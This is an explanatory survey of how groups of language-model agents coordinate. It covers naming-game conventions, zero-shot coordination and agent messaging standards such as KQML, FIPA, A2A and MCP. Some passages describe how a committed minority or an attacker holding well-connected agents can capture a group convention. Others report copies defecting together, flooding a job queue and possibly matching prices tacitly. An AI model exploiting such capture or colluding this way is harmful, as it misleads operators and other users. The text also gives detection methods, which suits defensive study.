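| Model | To overturn M, the favoured letter | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 3 | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
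| Llama 3.1 | 10 of 24 (42%) | none |
| Llama 2 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

Llama 3.1 groups that began on Q switched to M with no committed agents. The Claude groups came close to the human figure, but given the other results, no single percentage is safe to assume. The same model can be hard to move from one name and very easy to move from another. Each figure comes from only three to ten runs, and all four models are now old, so builders should measure the threshold for the model and names they plan to use. The change can also be quick. In one run in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, six committed agents out of 24 converted the rest within 162 games, or about 13 per agent.

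The position of the committed agents matters as much as their number. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of 10,000 agents with choice probabilities taken from four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. In networks where a few agents had many contacts, the median threshold for overturning a convention was 16% when the committed agents were placed at random, 35% when they had the fewest contacts and 3% when they had the most. An attacker who controlled the 300 best-connected agents could therefore have the same effect as one who controlled 1,600 random ones. For most of the models, groups with limited contacts were also easier to overturn than groups in which anyone could meet anyone, so a test on a freely mixing group may overstate how safe a real one is.

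### Whether the models are repeating what they have read

Researchers have published on the naming game for decades, and language models have probably been trained on much of that work. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents may be reproducing a result learned in training. They described the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled a known theory, what a player should do after a match and how the game would end. Most models recognized a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice. Fewer predicted that everyone would end up making the same choice. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the experiment's code limited an agent's options to the last name that had matched, which would make further matches on that name trivial.

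Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, asked models whether they faced one player or a whole population. The models always answered that there was one other player. An agent that believed this should stick with the first name that worked, but if all agents did so, different pairs would settle on different names and the group would never agree. They add that knowledge of the game can't explain why one letter wins more often than another, or why the pattern varies between models. It also can't explain why committed minorities succeed, since the textbook advice is to keep a convention that works.

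Barrie and Törnberg do establish that the models know this kind of game. The experiment therefore can't show that agents without such knowledge would discover the value of matching, or that today's agents would coordinate on a problem unlike anything in their training text. Their objection doesn't explain which of ten equivalent letters a particular group chooses, because the models can't have learned that from any text.

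The reply is convincing about bias and committed minorities but less convincing about sticking with the first success. A model could have learned from its training to copy what its recent partners did, and this habit would lead a group to agree even if each agent thought it had only one partner. Later work weakens the objection about the code. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026) offered agents all ten letters in every game, and the number of letters in use still fell quickly.

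If agents face a familiar kind of problem, it matters little to their builder whether they learned the habit of matching from textbooks. People's behaviour also depends on what they have read. Barrie and Törnberg themselves cite research in which economics students were more likely than others to reach the equilibrium in coordination games.

### When groups agree, split or stall

Agents can agree without any memory or reward if they can see what everyone else currently chooses. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, divided groups of up to 1,000 agents evenly between two meaningless options. They then repeatedly picked one agent, showed it the others' choices and asked it to choose again. For nearly all of the models, the chance of choosing the first option was close to

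P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)].

Here m is the first option's lead as a share of the group, and β, the "majority force", measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. Suppose 60 of 100 agents choose the first option, so m is 0.2. If β is 1, the next agent chooses that option with a probability of 60%, which reproduces the existing split. If β is 3, the probability is 77%, and the majority tends to grow.

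The majority force, β, must be stronger to produce complete agreement than to produce a lasting majority. Even when everyone agrees, an agent that chooses again leaves the majority with probability about e^(−2β). If each agent in a group of N chose once more, about N·e^(−2β) would leave, which is less than one only if β is greater than ½ ln N. For 1,000 agents, β has to exceed about 3.5. Groups with β between 1 and this threshold have a clear majority but keep some dissenters, and groups with β below 1 do not form a lasting majority.

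For most models, β fell as the group grew, so each had a size limit beyond which complete agreement became very unlikely. This was about 30 agents for Llama 3, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000. But Llama 3 agents agreed in groups of 200 when Flint Ashery and colleagues gave them pairwise games, rewards and a memory, so the limit depends on the set-up as well as the model. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, reports De Marzo's caution that such agreement is only one basic requirement for teamwork and does not prove that agents can cooperate on complicated jobs.

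#### Memory

Agents that meet only one partner at a time need some memory to agree on a convention. In *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, Saab and Abdallah (2026) ran groups of ten agents that chose among ten made-up labels for 200 rounds. Without a record of past games, none of 45 randomly paired groups ended in agreement. With a record of three or ten games, all 90 groups agreed at least briefly.

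Some of these groups then lost their agreement. In a wider set of runs, groups running on Qwen2.5-14B reached agreement and then lost it in all 72 cases, compared with 3 of 72 for groups running on the larger Qwen2.5-32B. The smaller model gave far too much weight to the latest game. When four records supported one label and the most recent supported another, the smaller model chose the most recent label 69% of the time, compared with 3% for the larger model. An agent with this bias can abandon a well-established convention after a single stray choice.

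Longer memory does not always help agents agree, because old records also preserve old disagreements. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert tested 16 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, each with three fixed neighbours. In networks with short paths between all agents, groups settled after 419 games when agents remembered two games and after 615 when they remembered ten. In networks with tighter clusters, the longer memory reduced the time from 926 games to 190, because each cluster quickly fixed on its own name. Longer memory left more competing names in both kinds of network.

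#### Contacts

Groups of neighbouring agents that use different names compete slowly at their borders. Baronchelli reports that in the classical game, the number of games that N agents need to reach agreement grows as N³ when they are arranged in a line and can talk only to their neighbours. Ten times as many agents therefore need a thousand times as many games. A few random links between distant agents restore the usual growth of N^1.5.

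Language-model agents may need only a modest number of contacts to agree fairly quickly. Passaro and colleagues found that simulated agents based on the model QwQ-32B took up to 12 times as long to agree with four contacts each as they did when any agent could meet any other. With 16 contacts each, they took at most 1.8 times as long. The shape of the network also occasionally changed which word won. Given "she" and "he", simulated GPT-4o agents nearly always settled on "she" when any agent could meet any other, but groups of 100,000 agents with four contacts each always settled on "he". In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, however, the same word won most runs in every network.

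#### Choosing partners

Many systems use a program to decide which agents talk to each other, and its choices can reinforce disagreements within the group. Saab and Abdallah tested a program that paired agents with similar preferences. A group that mixed four models never reached agreement in 27 runs, even though every agent played in every round. When a weaker version of this pairing rule left some agents without partners, the groups ended in agreement in 21 of 189 runs. Shuffling the partners of the agents that played raised this to 31, and also spreading the same number of games more evenly across the group raised it to 78. A program that repeatedly pairs agents because they worked well together could plausibly create factions in the same way.

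Seeing other agents' labels does not lead to agreement if agents ignore them. In one mixed group, Yi-1.5-6B agents saw other models' labels about a thousand times but adopted them in at most 3% of cases, and the group often ended divided eight to two. Groups made up only of Yi agents had agreed in 17 of 18 runs. By contrast, *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports that the stronger model's name took over in mixed groups from seven model families. Anyone combining models therefore has to test the actual combination, because good results for each model alone do not guarantee agreement in a mixed group.

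### Choosing the settings

A written rule is the better choice for anything the builder can foresee and control. The builder can also let the agents settle on a name in a trial, check that it is acceptable, and then add it to their instructions as a written rule. If the convention has to emerge while the agents work, most of the available settings involve a trade-off.

| Setting | Benefit of increasing it | Cost of increasing it |
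|---|---|---|
| Games remembered | A minority finds it harder to overturn the convention | Factions last longer |
| Contacts per agent | The group usually agrees sooner | The builder has more connections to run and secure |
| Agents with very many contacts | Names spread quickly through them | An attacker needs to control fewer agents |
| Size of the group | The winning name becomes more predictable | Complete agreement may become impossible |

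A reasonable first trial would give each agent 16 randomly chosen contacts and a memory of about five games. The program should show both partners' choices after every game and shuffle the order of the options, so that agents do not settle on a name just because it comes first. It should also pair agents from different factions if the group stops making progress.

### Signs of a bad or captured convention

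A group of agents can have a high success rate and still be split into factions. In the clustered networks that Mehdizadeh and Hilbert tested, agents with a ten-game memory matched their partners 89% of the time while different clusters kept different names. Builders should therefore count the names in use across the whole group. Agents that link two clusters are especially worth watching, because they encounter both names and fail more often than their neighbours.

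If the same name wins every time the group starts over, the likely cause is a bias in the model. The builder can check by running the group with other names for the same options. This matters most when the choice has real consequences, such as which supplier to call first.

Unanimity is also poor evidence that a choice is correct. Saab and Abdallah gave groups of six agents 100 general-knowledge questions on which the model was especially uncertain. When agents mixed freely, all six agreed on a wrong answer in 28% of runs and on the right one in 14%. Pairing similar agents lowered these figures to 18% and 8% but hardly changed the share of correct answers. Someone has to check a convention against the right answer where one exists, and also check habits, such as cheating, that agents may copy from one another.

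A convention is captured when a committed minority imposes it on the group. While the minority is too small to impose its choice, a group that used to match almost every time has occasional but persistent failures, always involving the same few agents. If the minority grows large enough, the success rate dips and then recovers as the group settles on a different name. However, a change of name does not prove an attack, since the Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without outside pressure.

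To find committed agents, the builder can give each agent a test history in which every recent partner used another name. An ordinary agent should usually switch, while a committed one will not. The builder also needs to test clean copies of the same model for comparison, because some models are less ready to switch by default. When Saab and Abdallah showed models three records that all favoured one label, the Qwen2.5 models preferred that label in all 30 trials for each of two labels, but Yi did so in only 15 trials for one label and 22 for the other. It makes sense to start with the agents that have the most contacts, since they can do the most damage.

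## Coordinating with unfamiliar partners and with identical ones

Agents in the naming game reach a convention by playing with one another many times, but some agents have no shared history to learn from. A shopping agent may deal with a particular seller's agent only once, and 30 copies of a model may all start work at the same moment. Agents that trained together often rely on private conventions, so they fail to match a stranger's choices. Copies of one model tend to have the opposite problem, choosing alike and getting in each other's way when they should do different things.

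### The lever game

Zero-shot coordination is the task of working with an independently developed partner without prior practice or discussion. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a game for two strangers. Each player picks one of ten levers without seeing the other's choice. If both pick the same lever, they score 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the remaining one. If they pick different levers, they score nothing.

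Players who could talk would agree on a 1-point lever. Strangers can't single out one of the nine 1-point levers. If each picks one of them at random, they match one time in nine and earn 0.11 points on average. If both choose the 0.9-point lever, they earn 0.9 points every time.

A player doesn't need to be sure that its partner will see this. Suppose the partner takes the 0.9 lever with probability q and otherwise picks one of the nine 1-point levers at random. Choosing the 0.9 lever then earns 0.9q on average, and choosing any 1-point lever earns (1 − q)/9. The 0.9 lever is better whenever q exceeds 1/9.1, or about 11%.

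Self-play, the usual way to train cooperative agents, steers them away from the safe lever, the only one on which strangers could agree. In self-play, an agent practises with a copy of itself, and the two can settle on, for example, the third lever and score 1 every time, which is more than the 0.9 they would score with the safe lever. In the experiments of Hu and colleagues, self-play agents scored 1 in training and then failed when paired with agents from other training runs.

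Hu and colleagues proposed a different training rule, other-play. Before each practice game, a program randomly relabels everything that could be swapped without changing the game. Here it shuffles the nine 1-point levers for one of the two players. The 0.9 lever keeps its place because its payoff sets it apart. An agent that always pulls lever 3 now matches its practice partner only one time in nine, while an agent that pulls the 0.9 lever still scores 0.9, so training finds the safe lever. In symbols, self-play looks for the pair of strategies π₁ and π₂ with the highest expected score J(π₁, π₂), while other-play maximizes

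E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))],

where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged and E is the average over all such relabellings.

### Other-play in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players can see each other's cards but not their own. They give each other hints about the cards' colours or numbers and try to play the cards of each colour in order. A perfect score is 25, and three mistakes end the game. Good players use hints to convey more than their literal meaning, which only works if the partner interprets them the same way. In one case, an agent used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but a separately trained partner took it to mean "play your second card".

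Swapping the colours doesn't change the game, so other-play shuffled them during training. Hu and colleagues also tried adding a training task in which agents predicted whether each of their cards was safe to play or discard. The table gives average scores.

| Training | With the partner from training | With a separately trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
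| Self-play and added task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play and added task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores in the middle column are almost equal, so testing agents only with their own training partners would show little difference between the four methods. Combining the added task with other-play worked best. The added task alone helped slightly more than other-play alone, probably because it encouraged agents to act on what they knew about the cards.

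Twenty members of a board game club then played one game each with an other-play agent and a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The test was small, but the other-play agent did better with 15 of the 20 decks and worse with only three.

Other-play requires the designer to list the possible swaps in advance, which is easy for card colours but hard for most real work. It can also fail to remove a private convention that treats all the colours alike, as when one other-play agent used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Other-play makes no use of names or markings either. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe it as assuming that players can agree on a learning algorithm but not on labels for their actions. If one of the 1-point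 levers were painted red, two people might well both choose it and earn 1, while two other-play agents would still choose the 0.9-point lever.

Agents that score well with partners from separate runs of the same training method may still do badly with other partners. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents trained with one newer method averaged 24.43 in Hanabi with agents from other runs of that method, but only 4.41 with a bot that follows conventions human players use.

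### Meeting at an obvious choice

People often coordinate with strangers by choosing whatever stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling called such a choice a focal point. For example, people who must pick the same number between 1 and 100 often choose 1, 50 or 100. Language models are trained on a great deal of human writing, so the same choices might stand out to them.

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested this with 16 models and 301 people. They asked open-ended questions, such as "name any city in the world". Some participants only had to give a valid answer, some were rewarded for matching an unseen partner's answer, and others were rewarded for giving a different one. The table shows how often two answers matched.

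| Task | Two copies of a model | Two different models | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 58% | 36% | 14% |
| Match the partner | 72% | 52% | 31% |
| Differ from the partner | 27% | 8% | 4% |

The models were much better than people at matching a partner's answer and worse at giving a different one. Habit explains only part of their success at matching, because they changed their answers to suit the task. They chose the number 1 in 5.8% of cases when any positive number would do, but in 78.8% when they had to match a partner.

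Models do less well when the obvious choice depends on culture. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on multiple-choice questions and compared some of them with groups of about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. On matching tasks, the models did about as well as the people in Amsterdam but clearly worse than those in Nottingham. Asking the models for the option most culturally relevant to humans closed the gap. More reasoning didn't help. One model wrote longer and longer justifications and then picked the first option on the list, even though the options were in random order.

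An obvious choice can also lead two agents to different answers. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which one agent sees either a cat or a dog and its partner tries to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. The first agent can signal with a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that its partner can see the animal. Removing the wall guarantees a net 5 points. If the partner always guesses after a signal, signalling has an expected score of 10p − 10(1 − p), where p is the probability that the partner reads the light correctly. This exceeds 5 only when p is above 0.75.

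Nothing in the game connects the light with either animal, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro took "light on" to mean the cat, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 thought it naturally meant the dog. Some models reasoned from alphabetical order, which would fail if their partner had read the rules in German, where *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat). In another game, agents could coordinate on a lever with a payoff of 1.01 or on one marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff.

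Telling an agent that its partner is a copy of itself does not reliably help them coordinate. In the animal game, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 5% of cases when told this, down from 75%. It turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so its partner could learn nothing from the light. Ballestero and colleagues found that the same information improved matching and differing by only about two percentage points.

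A shared written rule worked better. Hayler and colleagues told agents to avoid any signal or division of roles that they could swap for an equivalent one, which is roughly the idea of other-play put into plain English. With this rule, agents in the animal game consistently removed the wall. The rule reduced failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five of nine for GPT-5.2. But it also made agents too cautious in games where they had time to form a convention, and they kept taking the safe option.

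### Agents that prepare for strangers

Newer models do much better when they have time to prepare. Chirra and colleagues gave each agent up to two hours to write a program that would play a cooperative game with an unfamiliar partner. The agent could test its program only by pairing it with a copy of itself, but was told to aim for a high score with independently written partners. In Overcooked V2, a cooking game, pairs of programs from separate runs of GPT-6 Astra averaged between 137 and 211 points in six kitchens, compared with −11 to 62 for separately trained other-play agents. Programs by different models also worked well together.

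The models might have seen these kitchens in training, but GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six, and its programs also worked together in two new kitchens. Shared training text may still have helped by giving the models similar ideas about what a sensible partner does, as people who cook together for the first time also have.

The difference from the animal game probably comes from both the models and the chance to revise. Chirra and colleagues found that weaker models scored lower and that repeated revision seemed essential for consistently good results. A newer model alone isn't enough, since GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2 when it had to choose without practice. The instructions also matter. When Chirra and colleagues asked for the highest score with a copy, more capable models produced programs that lost more of their score with separately written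 partners. Builders should therefore tell their agents if they will meet unfamiliar partners.

If unfamiliar partners follow a known convention, the builder can give the agents a written description of it, though this may not help with partners who don't use the convention. In Hanabi, programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 14.87 with the bot that follows human conventions. When the agents could read a description of those conventions, the average rose to 20.25, close to the 21.05 that two copies of the bot score together. The same description slightly lowered Fable's scores with bots trained on records of human games, from 19.34 to 18.17.

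### When copies choose alike

Similarity helps agents when they need to make the same choice but hinders them when they need to make different ones. Anthropic saw this in an early version of its game-building experiment, in which 30 agents on the same model started at the same time. Each could choose any name for its branch, a separate line of work in the shared code, but 18 chose "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked another group to create something impressive, over half the agents built one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

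Copies can also make the same harmful choice at once. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting (refusing to cooperate) whatever the others do, but all of them are worse off if everyone defects than if everyone cooperates. Players who meet repeatedly can often keep cooperating, because anyone who defects risks retaliation in later rounds. Anthropic's agents played a repeated version and could talk to each other, but they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

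In a third experiment, agents submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests.

Similarity was only one cause of the flooded queue. Any agent that wants its job accepted has a reason to ask often, so a mixed group might have flooded it too. But when every agent has the same idea at the same moment, none holds back while the others go first. Thinking alike can also help competing sellers match each other's prices without exchanging messages.

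### How much variation helps

Suppose 30 agents face 30 equally useful tasks, and each agent can do one. If they all choose the same task, they cover only that task, and the work of 29 agents is wasted. If each picks a task at random, the probability that an agent misses a given task is 29/30, and the probability that all 30 miss it is (29/30)³⁰, or about 36%. The group covers about 64% of the tasks on average, or 19 of the 30.

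Partial similarity also reduces the number of tasks covered. If 18 agents chose the same task, as with the branch name, and the other 12 picked at random, all 30 together would cover about 11 tasks.

Random choice is much better than uniform choice, but it rarely produces a perfect division. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, prove that if N agents choose independently among K targets and all have the same probabilities, the chance that they all choose different targets is at most

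(1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K).

This probability is 7/8 for two agents and eight targets, and about one in 776 billion for 30 agents and 30 tasks. By contrast, the same agents can all choose the same target with certainty. Copies that must divide work reliably therefore need something that differs between them, such as a number, a role or a record of what the others have taken.

### Ways to make copies differ

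The table compares five remedies for the 30-task example, assuming that copies choose alike unless something separates them.

| Remedy | Tasks covered | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19 on average | A reliable source of random numbers |
| Claims on a shared list | 30 | A list that every agent can read and change |
| Assigned roles | 30 | Someone who knows the tasks, or a rule linking roles to tasks |
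| Staggered starts | Up to 30 | Agents that check what earlier agents have chosen |
| Mixed models | At most one per model | Models that find different choices obvious |

**Random choice** is the simplest remedy, but language models are poor at it. When Ballestero and colleagues had models list up to 100 valid answers and then choose one at random, two copies still matched 12% of the time. This was less than half the rate without the list, but uniform random choices among 100 answers would match only 1% of the time. An ordinary program can make the random choice instead.

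Many models also have a temperature setting, which controls how random their output is. Raising it helped agents make different choices but made it harder for them to make the same one. Randomness should therefore be added only to choices where the agents have to differ.

**Claims on a shared list** remove most of the waste from random choice. Suppose every agent picks a task at random, only the first claim on each task counts, and the rejected agents pick again from what remains. The group would cover about 19 tasks after one round, 26 after two and 29 after three. The software that keeps the list must check and record each claim in a single step, because otherwise two agents that read the list at the same moment could take the same task.

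A list works only if the job has separate items to claim. When Anthropic had agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into software a computer can run, each agent could at first pick a different failing test. But compiling the core of the Linux operating system was a single large task, so every agent hit the same fault, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes.

Futurum Group's *Truth or Dare* notes that these agents already claimed tasks through lock files, so claiming tasks was not enough to solve the problem. According to InfoQ (2026), Nicholas Carlini, the researcher in charge, used GCC, an established compiler, to divide the work. GCC compiled some of the files and left the rest to the new compiler, with a different selection for each agent. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, the agents then saw different failures, and running 16 agents had not helped until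 this change.

**Assigned roles** let agents coordinate without messages during the work, but each role has to specify what the agent should do. Yuan and colleagues gave two copies of a model ten steps to collect eight balls. If both chose the same ball, neither got it. Calling one agent "Leader" and the other "Follower" did not help. With the temperature at zero, the agents chose the same ball, collided, changed their choices in the same way and collided again, so they never finished.

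Asking each agent to predict its partner's choice worked better, but the predictions were right only about 30% of the time when the agents had to divide the targets. Yuan and colleagues then asked each agent to work out whether the team had to divide the targets or meet at them, and which share belonged to its role. Across all the scenes tested, including some where agents had to choose the same target, this raised success from 71.1% to 99.6%. If the builder already knows the tasks, it is simpler to number the agents and tell agent 7 to take task 7.

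With **staggered starts**, later agents have different information than earlier ones had. Staggering helps only if each agent checks what the others have done before making its own choice, and it adds delay. If 30 agents start a minute apart, the last one begins 29 minutes after the first. A shared list gives the same information with less delay.

**Mixing models** reduced unwanted matches from 27% to 8% in Ballestero and colleagues' experiment. However, if copies of a model always chose alike, ten copies each of three models would cover at most three tasks. Different models are also more alike than their names suggest. Baronchelli (2026) warns in *Who governs the swarm?* that a market with millions of nominally independent participants can behave as if it had only a few if they think the same way. Mixing models made agents worse at matching when they needed to, so it suits groups that mostly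 need variety, such as a panel of reviewers.

A shared list is usually the best way to divide up work if the agents can reach one, and numbered roles are best if they can't. Neither would have helped with the job queue, because all the agents wanted the same thing. The owner of a queue has to limit how often each agent can ask, and can make agents wait a random time before trying again.

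## Choosing a language for messages between agents

Agents that claim tasks from a shared list still need to tell each other what they want and what they have done. The builder can have them write plain English, fill in typed records (messages with fixed, labelled fields), or use a formal language with defined message types and a logical notation for the content. Agents that train together can also develop a code of their own. Some agents can pass each other the numbers that a language model computes internally, without putting them into words.

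| Option | Precision | Coverage | Cost | Ease of reading and checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | Low unless the writer takes care | Almost anything | Nothing to design, but long messages | Easy to read, hard to check with a program |
| Typed record | High for the fields it has | Only what the fields allow for | Someone has to design the fields | Easy to read, and a program can check its form |
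| Formal agent language | High where agents share definitions | Whatever the vocabulary covers | Someone has to define the vocabulary and fit every agent to it | Specialists can read it, and a program can check its form |
| Learned code | High between agents that trained together | What came up in training | Expensive training, very short messages | People have to decode it first |
| Internal states | Keeps detail that words lose | Whatever the model can represent | Needs access to the models, but is fast | People cannot read it |

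A language that can express more is often less precise. Huhns and Stephens point out that a small language is easier to manage, but an agent must still be able to express what it means. English can describe almost anything, but many of its sentences have several meanings. Software in the 1990s also could not read English reliably, so researchers started with formal languages.

### KQML and shared vocabularies

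The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) came out of an early 1990s project of DARPA, the US defence research agency. It rests on the philosopher John Austin's idea that saying something is often doing something. Chopra and Singh (2011), in *Agent Communication*, give the example of an umpire who sends off a player, which makes the player have to leave rather than reporting that he or she must. KQML therefore labels every message with the type of act it performs and keeps the content separate.

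In KQML, the purchasing agent's request to "send the large order by Friday" could look like this:

```
(achieve
  :sender      purchasing-agent
  :receiver    warehouse-agent
  :reply-with  msg-17
  :language    KIF
  :ontology    warehouse-orders
  :content     (sent large-order friday))
```

The first word gives the type of act. Here, the sender uses `achieve` to ask the receiver to make the content true. It would use `tell` to state that the content is already true, or `ask-one` to ask a question about it. The warehouse agent repeats the label `msg-17` in its reply so the purchasing agent knows which message the reply answers. KIF, the Knowledge Interchange Format, is a notation for logic that both programs and people can read.

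The `:ontology` field identifies the ontology, a shared vocabulary that defines the objects, concepts and relationships in some area. In one that Huhns and Stephens use, the relationship `On` holds only between physical objects, so a program can reject the statement that a block is on a dream. The warehouse ontology could define `sent` as the moment when goods leave the building, `large-order` as the open order with the highest value, and `friday` as Friday in London time. KQML supplies none of these definitions. Without them, the formal message makes its type clear but is otherwise as ambiguous as the English one.

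Two agents that share a word may still apply it differently. Paggi and Cochez (2015), in *Indeterminacy Reduction in Agent Communication Using a Semantic Language*, describe a sender for whom people start to count as tall at 170 cm and are definitely tall at 180 cm, and a receiver whose thresholds are 185 cm and 195 cm. A person of 182 cm is then definitely tall to the sender and not tall at all to the receiver. The word "large" can cause the same problem, which agents can solve by stating the threshold in the definition or the message.

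Sometimes one agent uses a concept that the other's vocabulary lacks. Paggi and Cochez describe a third vocabulary, maintained by another agent or organization, that contains only the concepts both agents share and the broader categories above them. This saves the work of matching everything, but the agents lose detail whenever they have to use a broader category.

Chopra and Singh report that KQML gave designers no clear basis for choosing between message types, so many used `tell` for everything and put the real meaning in the content, each in their own way. As a result, agents from different teams had great difficulty communicating. KQML also relied on agents believing whatever other agents told them, which is safe only if one designer controls them all.

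### FIPA and the sender's beliefs

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a standards body of companies and universities, tried to solve these problems with its own language, FIPA ACL. FIPA (2002) defines 22 types of message and gives each a meaning in formal logic. The most basic is "inform". Agent i may inform agent j of a statement φ only if

Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ).

Bᵢφ means that the sender, i, believes φ. Bifⱼφ means that the receiver, j, believes either φ or its opposite, and Uifⱼφ means that j is unsure but thinks one of them more likely. The sender must therefore believe φ and must not believe that the receiver already has a view on it. The intended effect is that j comes to believe φ.

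Under FIPA's rules, the warehouse agent must itself believe that an order has left before it informs the purchasing agent. It should not send the message if it believes the purchasing agent has already seen the tracking notice, but it doesn't have to find out first what the purchasing agent knows. When the message arrives, the purchasing agent may conclude that the warehouse agent believes the order has left and wants it to believe so too. Whether the purchasing agent does so depends on how far it trusts the warehouse agent, so FIPA avoids KQML's assumption that receivers accept everything.

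FIPA defines other message types in terms of "inform". To "agree" is to inform the other agent that one intends to do what it asked, once some condition holds. In one example, an agent agrees to deliver a box but adds that the job has low priority. The only message type that every FIPA-compliant agent must support is "not-understood". An agent sends it to report that it did nothing in response to a message and to give a reason, such as an unknown ontology. FIPA concedes that the other agent may not understand the reason either. It also doesn't help when an agent misreads a message without noticing.

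### Public commitments

Nobody outside an agent can check whether it obeys FIPA's rule for "inform". Chopra and Singh imagine a merchant who wrongly tells a customer that a shipment will arrive on Wednesday. The merchant may have been mistaken, lied, or been unsure but keen to make the sale. The customer can't tell which without auditing the merchant's databases. Chopra and Singh conclude that beliefs are useful for designing a single agent but a poor basis for a language between agents. They say builders use FIPA's message sequences but never its formal definitions of meaning.

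This check is not much easier when the agents are language models, because researchers disagree about what counts as a model's belief, and a model's written reasoning may not match the process that produced its answer.

Chopra and Singh propose to define messages by the public commitments that they create. They write a commitment as C(debtor, creditor, condition, result): the debtor owes the creditor the result if the condition comes true. When the bookseller EBook offers Alice *Brave New World* for $12, the offer creates

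C(EBook, Alice, $12, book).

If Alice pays, EBook's commitment to send her the book becomes unconditional, and it ends when EBook sends the book. Alice can release EBook from the commitment, and EBook can delegate it to another seller. Anyone who can see the payment and delivery records can check whether EBook kept the commitment, without knowing what EBook believed.

Commitments also give agents more freedom than a fixed sequence of messages. If a protocol requires offer, acceptance, delivery and payment in that order, a customer who pays early breaks it. Under the commitment rules, the customer can pay early because nobody has failed to do what they owe.

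Similar messages can create different commitments. A shop that quotes a price is normally offering to sell at that price, but a broker that quotes a share price is only reporting the last trade. A dozen general message types cannot capture such differences, so the builder has to define what each message commits its sender to. This doesn't require a new message format, as Fornara, Vigano and Colombetti showed by defining messages by their effects on commitments while keeping a syntax compatible with FIPA's.

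Commitments make promises checkable but not unambiguous. If the warehouse agent commits to sending "the large order by Friday", the two agents can agree that the commitment exists and still disagree about whether the warehouse kept it.

### What A2A and MCP standardize

Today's best-known protocols leave most of the meaning to natural language. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets an agent hand work to another agent, which may belong to a different company. An agent that receives a job through A2A may well use MCP to call the tools it needs.

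Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024, and Google released A2A in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June. A2A reached version 1.0 in March 2026. According to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), A2A has since joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation directs. The current version of MCP is named after its release date, 2026-07-28.

| | A2A 1.0 | MCP 2026-07-28 |
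|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Each agent publishes a card with its skills, address and login methods | Each server lists its tools |
| Message format | Parts that contain text, files, links or structured data | A request with a tool's name and arguments |
| State of the work | Task states such as "working", "input required" and "completed" | Each call stands alone, with an optional extension for longer tasks |
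| Left to natural language | What the task is, what each skill covers and whether the result is any good | What each tool is for and, often, what its results mean |

In an example from *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), a program calls a tool named `search` with the argument `"q": "otters"`. If the tool needs a confirmation or a missing detail, the server returns "input_required" with a list of questions, and the program repeats the call with the answers. The server no longer keeps a hidden record of the session. To connect several calls, it gives the model a label to pass back, which Soria Parra and Delimarsky found works better because the model can see it. People who read the log can see it too. Willison (2026), in *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest (and inspired mcp-explorer and datasette-mcp)*, argues that MCP tools are easier to audit and control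 than an agent with a command line and internet access.

In A2A, the client sees the other agent's card, the task and its changes of state, but not the agent's tools, memory, model or plans (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). This avoids FIPA's problem with private beliefs. But the agent doing the work decides when to report a task as completed. A warehouse agent could report completion when the lorry leaves, even though the purchasing agent is waiting for the customer to receive the goods.

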